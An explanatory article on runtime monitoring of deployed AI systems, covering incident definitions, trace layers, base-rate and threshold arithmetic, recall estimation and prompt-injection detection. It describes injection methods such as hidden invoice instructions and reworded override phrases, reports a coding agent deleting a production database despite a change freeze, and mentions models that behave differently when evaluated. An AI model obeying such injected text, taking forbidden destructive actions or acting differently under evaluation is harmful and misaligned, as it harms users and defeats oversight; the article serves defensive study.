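# Detecting AI incidents: what runtime monitoring can and cannot catch

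## What counts as an AI incident, and where its traces appear

AI incident detection means watching an AI system after release to notice when it causes harm or breaks a rule. It borrows from the work of operations teams, who monitor whether software is running and how fast it responds, and security teams, who look for intruders and malware. Both are still necessary, but a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text) can do damage while every server runs normally and no intruder is present. It can produce false statements, expose a confidential document, or trigger a payment because a stranger's email contained an instruction to pay.

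There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main candidates. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts events that lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act's reporting duty also applies to harm that has already happened, with deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes events that nearly caused harm as well. California's SB 53 covers cases where a frontier model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

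A broader definition is more useful to someone who runs a monitoring system. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's behaviour, or an attack on the system, causes harm or breaks a security or safety rule. Including broken rules matters because they often leave a trace before any harm does.

### One request through a company assistant

A hypothetical company assistant handles 1,000,000 requests a day, about twelve every second. It uses 100,000 internal documents to answer questions, and can send email and issue refunds.

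The model did not learn those documents in training, so for each question, the software around it searches the collection and pastes the best matches into the text that the model receives. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a task calls for an action, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run an outside function, such as `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount. Ordinary software runs the function and passes the result back. A model that uses tools to work through a task in several steps is called an agent.

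Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and that she wants her money back. Her request leaves evidence at seven points, the monitoring layers:

- Input: the message, the time, and the account that sent it.
- Retrieval: the documents that the search fetched, here the refund policy and two earlier emails about the order.
- Model: the name and version of the model, the company's standing instructions to it, the length of the text in and out, and the response time.
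- Tool call: `issue_refund`, with order 4417 and 39 euros, and the payment system's reply.
- Output: the message that goes back to the customer.
- Network: the connections to the payment company and the mail server.
- Many sessions taken together: one kettle refund is unremarkable, but if kettle refunds tripled this week, only the total shows it.

Every record from a single task carries the same identifier, which links the records into a trace. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) guide *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (27 October 2025) includes most of these fields. It also advises operators to keep the raw output, because a model will generally not produce the same text twice from the same input. An investigator therefore cannot reliably find out what the customer read by running the request again.

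Real traces are incomplete. OpenTelemetry, a project that publishes common formats for software logs, has conventions for AI systems, and vendors use them. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, labels the steps of a trace with names such as `chat`, `retrieval` and `execute_tool`. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* are still marked "Development". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* make recording the list of available tools optional, so a default trace may show that the assistant issued a refund but not what else it could have done.

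### Five types of incident

Each of the following could happen to the company assistant.

- Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it into the chat, or plant it in something the model reads later, which makes it indirect. A supplier's invoice might contain, in white letters on a white page, an order to email the latest contract to an outside address.
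- Harmful or false output: the assistant assures a customer that the warranty covers water damage, and it doesn't.
- Data leakage through retrieval: an intern asks about pay scales, and the search fetches a spreadsheet of individual salaries that the intern has no right to open.
- Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, in its behaviour, or in what counts as a correct answer. The company shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30, the old policy stays in the document collection, and the assistant goes on approving refunds at 45 days.
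- Unauthorised tool use: a customer asks where her parcel is, and the assistant refunds the order.

One incident can belong to several types. The invoice would produce an injection, an unauthorised email and a leaked contract, all in one trace. Sidhu and colleagues observe that some classification schemes sort incidents by cause and others by harm, and that a database can reasonably use several. The overlap helps detection, because a system that misses the white text might still catch the email.

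### Attempts, near misses and realised harm

If an email contains a hidden demand for a refund and the model ignores it, that is an attempt. If the model requests a refund of 900 euros and the payment system refuses because the sum is above its limit, that is a near miss, because the model broke a rule but a later control prevented the loss. If the payment goes through, that is a realised incident.

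Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems where to draw the line between a near miss and an incident, and whether a recurring fault is one incident or many. In a system that handles a million requests a day, a fault that affects one request in a thousand would produce 1,000 bad replies daily, which could be counted as one incident or as 1,000. They also note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

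*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a newer public catalogue, contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. It marks harm as realised only where a real party suffered a consequence. Harm counts as realised in the July 2025 case where a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave it alone. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send data out without the user clicking on anything in the email. Kumar and colleagues list this case as demonstrated because they found no documented harm to a customer.

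Of the 487 records, 92 are failures with no adversary, and 87 of those involved realised harm. A detector of attack text would have had nothing to find in them. InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 injection tests, contains no such cases, so a good score on it is no evidence about these failures. In 36 records, a person acted on the system's output, and 31 of those ended in realised harm. The decisive step in these 36 happened outside the software, where the operator may have no log.

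None of these numbers is a failure rate, and Kumar and colleagues warn against reading them that way. Their registry samples what people chose to publish and doesn't count the agents that ran without trouble. Across the whole catalogue, 184 records involved realised harm, but that share depends heavily on the mix of sources. Responsible disclosures and research demonstrations account for 285 records, of which only five involved realised harm. The catalogue also includes 44 records of non-generative physical systems, 43 of which involved realised harm, and these are a poor guide to an office assistant. One curator decided the initial labels and a second reviewer could see them while checking, so there is no independent measure of agreement. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. The registry can support the claim that harm occurs without an attacker,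 and in enough documented cases that monitoring for attacks alone leaves a known gap.

### Why every check can stay green

Web software signals success with the status code HTTP 200. *FailureAtlas* (2026) points out that common monitoring tools such as Prometheus and Datadog treat a request as successful if it returns that code within the permitted time. This test is sensible for a page that either loads or doesn't, but it doesn't check whether an answer is true.

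Failures of this kind can start in the tools. *SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) queried one commercial data service four times, changing only the filters for job seniority and company size. With `vp` and `51,200`, the format the vendor expects, the service returned 28,417 results. Writing `vice_president` instead returned zero. Writing the size range as `51-200` returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. All four replies had HTTP status 200 and no error field. If the company assistant searched for a customer's orders from the last 30 days using the wrong date format, it might receive every order she ever placed and approve a refund on that basis.

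A model can make an error worse by turning it into fluent prose. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a single personal-assistant system. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, and all of them passed during most of the incidents. In one case, error messages from a failed request got into the source material for a digest. The model wrote them up as an analysis of an invented "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as routine news. Wu calls this pattern "fail-plausible".

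The failures in Wu's set went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output caught about 70% of them. During the 60-day failure, diagnostic tools that lacked the necessary permissions returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. The set covers only one system, and Wu selected incidents that the automatic checks had missed, which partly explains why the checks performed poorly. Wu and an AI collaborator also classified the incidents themselves.

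In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), humans rather than monitors reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, against 13.7% for other cloud services. Some of that gap may come from the AI services' immaturity, since 45.9% were still in development or preview. Tests before release can also miss failures. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures, in which unit tests passed despite security omissions, in 1,030 execution traces from seven agent frameworks.

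Another standard security tool is the signature, a fixed pattern, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file, that marks something as known to be bad. Signatures work because attackers often reuse the same file, but attackers can vary free text far more easily. "Ignore your previous instructions" can become "the finance team has changed the procedure, please proceed as follows", or the same thing in Portuguese, with much the same effect on the model. The original phrase also appears harmlessly in staff training courses on prompt injection. False output has no fixed string to list, since "the warranty covers water damage" may be true of one kettle and false of another. Drift can occur without any single message looking wrong.

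The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) calls conventional rule-based detection insufficient for AI systems, and suggests looking for unusual inputs and outputs and analysing how data flows. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* still recommends blocking known-bad inputs within the first hour of an incident, but treats this as triage, not a lasting fix. Signatures remain useful when the target is a fixed string, such as an access key in a reply.

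### Where each type leaves traces

CoSAI lists ten kinds of telemetry (records that a system collects automatically as it runs) and the threats that each can reveal. Sorting that material by incident type, and adding a network column because CoSAI advises operators to link AI events with network and login records, gives roughly this:

| Incident type | Input | Retrieval | Model | Output | Tool call | Network | Many sessions |
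|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Instructions in the user's text | Instructions in a document or email | Unusual text length | Reply unrelated to the request | Action outside the request | Data going to a new address | Similar attack text from many accounts |
| Harmful or false output | Question in a high-risk field | No document that supports the answer | Low confidence score | False claim or unsafe advice | Wrong value from a tool | Usually nothing | Rise in complaints |
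| Data leakage through retrieval | Repeated probing | Document outside the user's rights | Unusual text length | Personal or secret data | Email containing the data | Transfer to an outside host | One account reaching many files |
| Drift | New topics or wording | Outdated or altered documents | New version | Change in tone or strictness | Change in refund rate | Usually nothing | Gradual shift in any of these |
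| Unauthorised tool use | No request that matches the action | Instruction in a document | Unusual chain of steps | Reply that omits the action | Tool, arguments and permissions | Connection to an outside service | Many small refunds |

An entry means that evidence can appear at that layer, but a detector may still miss it. CoSAI's telemetry table does not include measured detection rates.

### Who can see what

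No single party sees all of this. The model provider, the company that built and hosts the model, can see the text that goes in and out, often for many customers at once, and can run its own filters on it. It cannot tell from the text alone that order 4417 never existed, or that the intern lacked the right to open the spreadsheet. The deploying company can check both, but it sees the model only from outside and may not be able to explain why answers changed after an update. CoSAI assigns incident detection, application-level filtering and control of prompts to deployers, and the robustness of the model, its standard guardrails and the infrastructure it runs on to providers.

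The outside victim sees only the result, such as a rejected warranty claim or colleagues who suddenly know their salary. Both companies may miss some incidents with diffuse effects, but a complaints address can help detect them. Sidhu and colleagues say that detection in those cases depends entirely on reports from the people affected.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered practitioners' views on such problems for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published the results as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They held three workshops in April and May 2025, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted the notes and excerpts by theme. They report over 250 attendees in total, though the figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes and are near-verbatim. This method can identify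 what practitioners find difficult, but it cannot measure how often each difficulty leads to a missed incident.

Fragmented logging was one such difficulty. In the kettle case, the provider may hold the model's text, while the company's search system holds the list of documents and the payment company holds the record of the refund. Unless all three store the same identifier, nobody can put the trace back together. Some of the trace may not exist, because employees who use AI services through personal accounts leave the company no records to inspect.

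Privacy limits what anyone may keep or share. Activity logs can contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that timestamps and activity details may identify a user even when the log contains no names. Microsoft notes that privacy-protecting defaults reduce the evidence available after an incident, and advises companies to resolve this conflict between privacy and evidence beforehand.

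Workshop participants also described a lack of trusted standards for what to monitor, which tools to use, and how to respond to an anomaly. Use cases differ so much that a measure built for one may not work for another. High-quality ground truth, meaning correct labels for scoring a detector, was also often missing. Without it, a company cannot work out what share of incidents it catches or what share of its alerts are real.

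### Seeing a fault and stopping it

The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes observability (how well people can understand a system's state, the basis for its decisions and its data flows) from controllability (the ability to halt or change its behaviour on purpose). A company can have one without the other. If the refund tool has no off switch, staff may see improper refunds in the assistant's log but be unable to stop them. If staff can switch off the whole assistant but have no record of which document caused the problem, they have to shut down a service that handles a million requests a day because of one file. The institute regards having neither observability nor controllability as the most dangerous state.

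One of its hypothetical scenarios is close to the company assistant. Company G supplies a language model, Company H adapts it for call centres, and Company I deploys it with RAG over a list of frequently asked questions. An injection hidden in that list makes the assistant tell customers "All returns are free". The message spreads on social media, and the warehouse descends into chaos. Neither G nor H finds a fault on its side, there is no trace of the modification, and the project returns to the trial stage with the cause unknown. The institute proposes recording the retrieved sources and the full prompt for each answer, and making the retrieval component separable so that operators can isolate it while the rest keeps running. The good outcome it describes with these measures in place is also hypothetical and does not come from a test.

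Some experimental evidence suggests that a warning alone achieves little. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) covers tool replies that look valid but contain a wrong number, as in the data service above. Unguarded agents gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time. With a warning attached to the suspect reply, they were still wrong 70.1% of the time, although many mentioned the warning. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut the error rate to 18.2%, with large differences between models. When the harness, the software around the model, withheld the suspect value, 1.7% of answers were wrong. That gain came from agents declining to answer, not from finding the right number. When the check was itself a learned model, and so could be mistaken, the harness only issued a warning.

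## How to write and test a detection objective

A detector is a rule, statistical test or model that turns recorded evidence into an alert or no alert. It can miss a real incident, or it can flag a harmless request. Three measures describe how well it does:

- Recall is the share of real incidents that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are real incidents.

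People easily confuse the false-positive rate with precision, which is the share of alerts that are genuine. A false-positive rate of 1% means that the monitor flags 1% of harmless requests, not that 99% of its alerts are genuine. The company assistant receives almost a million harmless requests a day, so a 1% rate would produce almost 10,000 false alerts a day.

### From the base rate to the number of alerts

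Suppose 10 of the assistant's 1,000,000 daily requests are real incidents, a base rate of 0.001%. A detector with 90% recall flags 9 of the 10. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the other 999,990 requests, so roughly one alert in 1,100 is real. At three minutes per alert, reading them all would take more than sixty people working eight-hour shifts each day.

With a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the same detector produces 9 true alerts and about 10 false ones. Precision rises from 0.09% to 47%, and one person can read the alerts in an hour.

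Bayes' rule gives the general form. Let N be the number of events, b the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The detector raises N × b × r true alerts and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Precision is the true alerts divided by all alerts, and N cancels out:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When incidents are rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so precision reaches one half only if f falls to about b × r. For the company assistant, that is a false-positive rate of 0.0009%. Better recall hardly improves precision. At a 1% false-positive rate, going from 90% to 100% recall adds one true alert a day to 10,000 false ones.

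*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to computer security. The fallacy is ignoring the base rate when judging what an alarm means. Its example is a small network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Counting every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, 66% of alarms would be real. Cutting recall to 70% would lower that only to 58%. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, about 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every intrusion.

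Axelsson then compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Those that looked for unusual behaviour did worst, while some that matched known attack patterns came close to the required rate. The detectors are decades old and he calls his base rate subjective, so only the arithmetic applies to AI systems.

He also needed to know how many false alarms people will tolerate. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he turned to studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships. They suggested that most operators would lose all trust in a device by the time half its alarms were false. If office staff behave the same way, even the mix of 9 true and 10 false alerts may be too noisy.

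Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading when incidents are this rare. A detector that never raises an alert correctly classifies 999,990 of the assistant's requests, which makes it 99.999% accurate. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) notes that if all errors are equally bad, labelling everything as harmless is often the right choice with such data.

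### Messages, sessions and accounts

All these rates depend on which unit the company counts as one event. Suppose the million requests form 200,000 sessions from 50,000 accounts, and 2,000 of the requests lead to a refund. Suppose also that the ten incidents are all improper refunds, each from a different account. The table applies 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate to each unit.

| Unit | Units a day | Base rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
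|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Session | 200,000 | 0.005% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Account | 50,000 | 0.02% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Refund call | 2,000 | 0.5% | 9 | 2 | 82% |

A vendor who quotes a false-positive rate of 0.1% without a unit could mean any of these rows.

Grouping requests into sessions does not by itself reduce false alerts. If the software flags a session whenever it flags any of the session's five requests, a 0.1% false-positive rate per request becomes about 0.5% per session, and the thousand false alerts remain. A session-level detector does better only if reading the whole conversation makes it more accurate. Restricting the detector to refund calls reduces false alerts more reliably, because it skips 998,000 requests in which an improper refund cannot happen.

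Recall also depends on the unit being counted. If a detector flags half of all malicious messages, its recall per message is 50%. If each attacking account sends ten such messages and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten is only about 0.1%, so recall per attacking account is close to 100%.

Published figures also depend on whether they count messages or users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change significantly as its methods mature.

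A single message can also be too little to judge. In a separate post on context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI writes that signs of risk can be spread across several messages or buried in ordinary talk. But waiting to judge a larger unit delays detection. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents reviews their work after each session ends, by which time an agent may already have acted.

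### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score that triggers an alert. Lowering that threshold catches more incidents but also flags more harmless requests.

If the score is a probability p that the event is an incident, the choice depends on two costs. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alert and C_FN the cost of a missed incident. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and staying quiet has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The alert is therefore cheaper when

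p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001) set out the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Ling and Sheng derive this short form, in which correct decisions carry no loss. In incident detection, that means assuming that an alert about a real incident averts the whole loss.

If a false alert costs the company 5 euros in staff time and customer annoyance, the threshold for a 900-euro refund is 5/905, or 0.55%. For the 39-euro kettle, it is 5/44, or 11%. One detector can therefore need different thresholds for different refund amounts. Elkan gives a similar example with credit cards, where the loss from approving a fraudulent payment is the amount of the payment.

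If the alert comes late and staff can recover only half of the 900 euros, the threshold doubles to about 1.1%. If they can recover nothing, saving that money can't justify the alert at any probability, though the alert might still help prevent the next loss.

The costs also need to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises a published cost table for bank loans that assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of money either way. The short form can lead to a similar mistake, because it counts staff time only for false alerts when staff also spend time on true ones. If the whole 5 euros is staff time, correcting for this raises the 900-euro threshold only from 0.55% to 0.56%, but raises the kettle's from 11% to 13%.

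Another mistake is to use the ratio of the two costs as the threshold. A worked example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, assigns a cost of 1 to a false positive and 5 to a false negative. The example cites Elkan and gives the threshold as 1/5, but his formula gives 1/6.

A larger error comes from treating the detector's score as the probability of an attack in the live system. Suppose a team trains its detector on equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, and the detector gives a new request a 99% probability of being an attack. The odds are 99 to 1 in the training mix. In the live system, harmless requests outnumber attacks by about 100,000 to 1, so the odds become 99 to 100,000 and the true probability is about 0.1%. That is too low to justify an alert even for the 900-euro refund. Elkan proves the formula for this correction, which assumes that live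 attacks and harmless requests look like those in training and only their proportions differ.

Some detectors rank events well but estimate probabilities poorly. For these, Ling and Sheng describe a simpler method of trying different cut-offs on labelled examples and keeping the one with the lowest total misclassification cost. The examples need to include incidents and other events in realistic proportions, or be weighted to match those proportions.

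The cost rule can still produce more alerts than staff can review carefully. Just above the 0.55% threshold, roughly 180 events are harmless for every real incident. The rule assumes that reviewers read the last false alert of the day as carefully as the first, but Axelsson's evidence about operators casts doubt on that. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when hackers are rare, while ignoring signals makes the system useless. It analyses "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. A simpler remedy is an alert budget, a limit on how many alerts staff will review in a day. If the cost rule would produce more alerts than the budget allows, the company has to raise the threshold and accept more missed incidents, or pay for more reviewers.

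### Why recall in the field is usually unknown

Staff review only the requests that trigger alerts, so they learn which alerts were false but not how many incidents were missed. A company can therefore measure precision, and closely estimate the false-positive rate, as part of its ordinary work, but it cannot measure recall that way. If staff confirm nine incidents today, recall would be 90% if there were 10 incidents in total and 10% if there were 90, and staff would see the same alerts either way.

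When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the trial looked for harm, how many patients it studied, and for how long. The same questions apply to a month without reported AI incidents.

Testers can estimate recall by planting incidents and counting how many the detector flags. The company could send the assistant 300 invoices with hidden instructions, using test accounts that cannot move real money. This measures recall only on attacks that the testers thought of. In the largest evaluation that Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply on previously unknown attacks. Real attackers can also adapt to the detector.

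Planted cases should also look like ordinary traffic, including in difficulty. OpenAI deliberately fills its pre-release tests with hard conversations, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. Rao and colleagues cite findings that some models can tell when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in ordinary use.

Random audits don't depend on the testers' assumptions, because reviewers read a random sample of what the detector did not flag, but they rarely catch rare misses. If the detector misses one improper refund a day and staff audit 400 of the day's million requests, they will find a miss about once every seven years. If they audit 400 of the day's 2,000 refunds instead, they will find one every five days on average. Each miss they find represents five, because they read one refund in five.

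This narrower audit finds only incidents that end in a refund, so auditing a small sample of everything else is still worthwhile. Auditors also make mistakes and disagree. In OpenAI's study, clinicians rating ChatGPT's replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. Two people should independently label at least part of any audit so that the company knows how far to trust the result.

A third method estimates recall from the overlap between two detectors, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose that in a month a text detector finds 180 confirmed incidents, a set of tool-call rules finds 150, and 90 appear on both lists. The text detector caught 90 of the 150 that the rules found, so its estimated recall is 60%. Dividing its 180 incidents by 60% gives an estimated total of 300. Together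 the detectors found 240 different incidents, so they both missed about 60.

The estimate assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that an incident caught by one is no more likely than any other to be caught by the second. This assumption often fails because some incidents are easy for every detector and others are hard for all of them. Suppose neither detector can catch 100 of the 300 incidents, and the detectors are independent on the remaining 200. They still find 180 and 150, but now 135 appear on both lists. Because the data contain no sign of the 100 missed by both, the calculation gives a total of 200 incidents and a recall of 90% for the text detector, when its real recall is 60%.

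Detectors that specialise in different attacks produce the opposite error, because their small overlap makes the estimated total too large. Customer complaints can serve as one of the two lists, since whether a customer complains probably has little to do with how an attacker worded an email. But customers rarely complain when they receive a refund by mistake.

### What a clean test result proves

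Even if the detector flags all 300 planted invoices, its recall might be below 100%. If it missed 1% of such invoices, the chance of seeing no miss in 300 independent tests would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So a perfect score on this test rules out miss rates above roughly 1% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The general shortcut is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/n after n tests with no misses. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have never had a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients, and credits the formula to Hanley.

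A test result applies only to incidents like those in the test. Catching instructions hidden in 300 invoices as white text on a white page is no evidence that a detector will catch instructions hidden in a calendar entry. Testing 300 copies of one invoice with different supplier names also doesn't count as 300 independent tests, because a detector that catches the first will probably catch the rest.

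The same rule shows how hard it is to prove a low false-positive rate. *The First Positive* gives the example of a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test produces no false positives among 13,000 healthy people, its precision appears to be 100%, but a single false positive would cut that to 4.9%.

For the company assistant, a test with no false alerts on 13,000 harmless requests is still consistent with a false-positive rate of 0.023%. That rate would mean about 230 false alerts a day and a precision below 4%. To support a claim of 0.001%, the company would need 300,000 harmless requests without a false alert. It can collect that many in less than a day by running the detector on live traffic without acting on its alerts, as long as staff check everything it flags. Planted incidents take much longer to make, so there will nearly always be less evidence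 on recall.

### A template

Companies often write objectives such as "The system must detect unauthorised refunds reliably and in real time." No system could fail this objective, because it does not define which refunds are unauthorised, set a number for "reliably", or name who has to act.

CoSAI recommends a playbook for each type of incident, with fields for detection, severity, containment, recovery and communication. Its list of fields includes no recall or false-positive rate, so a company has to add them. A testable version of the refund objective could look like this:

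| Field | Objective |
|---|---|
| Event | The assistant requests a refund that the customer did not ask for |
| Unit | One call to `issue_refund`, about 2,000 a day |
| Recall at a stated false-positive rate | At least 90% recall, while flagging at most 0.5% of proper refund calls |
| Time limit | Alert within 60 seconds of the call |
| Alert budget | 30 alerts a day, or 90 minutes of review |
| Action | The payment system holds the refund until a member of staff approves or cancels it |
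| Owner | Head of payment operations |
| Retest date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, its instructions or the refund tool changes |

With ten improper refunds a day, this detector would raise about 9 true alerts and 10 false ones. That is the same workload as the earlier detector with a false-positive rate of 0.001%. A rate of 0.5% is low enough here because the detector checks only refund calls. The budget of 30 leaves room for days with more alerts.

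The 60-second limit makes sense only because the payment system can hold a refund. If payments went out immediately, an alert a minute later would violate the assumption behind the cost rule, and the company would need a faster check or a payment delay.

The objective also needs a pass mark, fixed before the test. If the detector flags at least 280 of 300 varied planted cases, the result supports a recall of at least 90% with 95% confidence, because a detector with a true recall of 90% or lower would flag that many less than 5% of the time. Two weeks of live refunds, about 28,000 calls, are enough to check the false-positive rate.

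In a first test, the detector might flag 262 of the 300, or 87%. Somebody could call that reliable under the vague objective, but it fails the testable one, so the head of payment operations has to improve the detector, restrict what the assistant can refund, or approve a lower target.

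## Prompt injection

A prompt injection in a piece of text can lead to an improper refund. A company can look for the attack in the text itself, inside the model as it processes the text, or in the action the model then requests.

### Why a model cannot separate orders from information

When the company assistant answers a question, the software joins the company's standing instructions, the customer's message and the retrieved documents into one text. Labels mark where each part begins, but nothing forces the model to treat a document purely as information. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) write in *Get my drift?* that models tend to carry out any sentence that looks like an instruction, wherever it appears. They contrast this with some operating systems, which let a program write to a region of memory or execute it, but never both, so that incoming data cannot run as code.

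Training a model to ignore instructions in documents makes attacks less likely to succeed, but doesn't guarantee that they will fail. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested MetaSecAlign, a defence that uses this training. Fixed attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time. In a smaller test, where the attacker could revise each attack after seeing it fail, 25% succeeded.

A direct injection comes from the user. Dehghantanha (2026) points out in *SoK* that the attacker behind an indirect injection may never use the system. Instead, a user fetches the injected text without knowing what it contains.

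Indirect injection is harder to spot than direct injection. A direct attack comes from an account with a history of earlier messages, while an indirect one appears in the trace of a customer who did nothing wrong. The attack may also be one sentence in a twenty-page contract. Many detectors process only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words), so they would miss an instruction on page three.

Business documents are full of legitimate instructions. "Please pay within 30 days" is addressed to the accounts department, and a detector has to distinguish it from an instruction to the assistant. A detector that looks only for malicious content can miss an injected instruction that is harmless in itself. Abdelnabi and colleagues count any instruction that a model takes from a document as a security failure, because the problem is the instruction's source.

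### How AgentDojo tests an attack

Much of the evidence on agents comes from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel service and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and supplies the tool calls that solve each one. The simulated emails, calendar entries and web pages contain slots where testers can insert an attack.

Each security test pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a stranger. Code checks the agent's tool calls, and where possible the final state of the simulated bank or mailbox, to see which of the two the agent achieved. The original release had 629 pairs. The version that He and colleagues used has 944, and they kept 882 after removing cases outside the scope of their defence.

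The main result is the attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. It differs from a detector's miss rate because the model may not follow an injected instruction that the detector missed. Without any defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed 1.5% of attacks that told it to ignore its previous instructions, but 33% of those that posed as an important message from the user. If testers used only the first, older wording, the attack success rate would therefore be low even with a useless detector. Gemini 2.5 Flash is well behind the leading models of autumn 2026, so these figures are better evidence that wording matters than of how often a current assistant would follow such attacks.

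### Pattern rules and text classifiers

The simplest detector searches the text for fixed phrases. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) wrote rules of this kind for several types of attack, including demands to override instructions and attempts to extract the system's standing instructions. They tested the rules on 3,918 prompts, about half of them attacks. The rules raised no false alarms but caught only 3.5% of the attacks. Shire and Kim intended them as a lower bound, and a well-maintained list would presumably catch more.

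A trained text classifier instead learns from labelled examples and gives each new text a score. The best one Shire and Kim trained was a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a small language model that many of these detectors use. It caught 96% to 100% of each of six types of attack and flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts.

Results this good often depend on test data that closely resembles the training data. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) gives this explanation for another classifier's false-positive rate of 0.5%, measured on 465 test records from the same collection as its training data. That rate is little evidence of how the classifier would handle invoices.

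### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Shire and Kim also collected 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as computer security and how to design instructions for models. Their pattern rules flagged 23% of these, although the rules had raised no false alarms on the ordinary prompts. The DeBERTa classifier flagged 38%.

Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem, because the classifier gave many harmless prompts high scores. In one training run, about a third of the harmless prompts scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Shire and Kim tried every threshold that kept F1, a combined measure of recall and precision, at 0.95 or better on the main test. Even at the most favourable threshold, the classifier flagged an average of 23% of the look-alikes from public chat collections.

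The researchers also added harmless look-alikes to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts they had written themselves, but most false alarms on public prompts remained. The set is deliberately weighted toward difficult cases, so these percentages are not estimates for ordinary traffic.

An earlier test set, NotInject, consists of harmless prompts seeded with words common in attacks. Shire and Kim report that its creators blamed the false alarms on classifiers that had learned to react to particular words. The same team built a detector, PIGuard, to correct this. But when Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran PIGuard on harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, it flagged 29.5% of them, including a confirmation that read "Password updated.", which received the maximum score.

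Questions to the company assistant about the staff course on prompt injection would cause false alarms. Staff could scan the assistant's 100,000 internal documents in advance and clear each false alarm once, repeating the check only when a document changes. They cannot scan incoming email in advance.

### A question with a known answer

A known-answer test uses a second language model to check a document for injected instructions. The detector prompts this model to repeat a random secret string and ignore the text that follows, then adds the suspect document. If the string is missing from the reply, the model has probably followed an instruction in the document, and the detector raises an alert.

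*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) makes the bait model easier to distract by alternating between two training steps, and three rounds were enough. The first step searches for an injection that would mislead the main model while the bait model still repeats the string. The second adjusts the bait model so that this injection distracts it but clean text does not.

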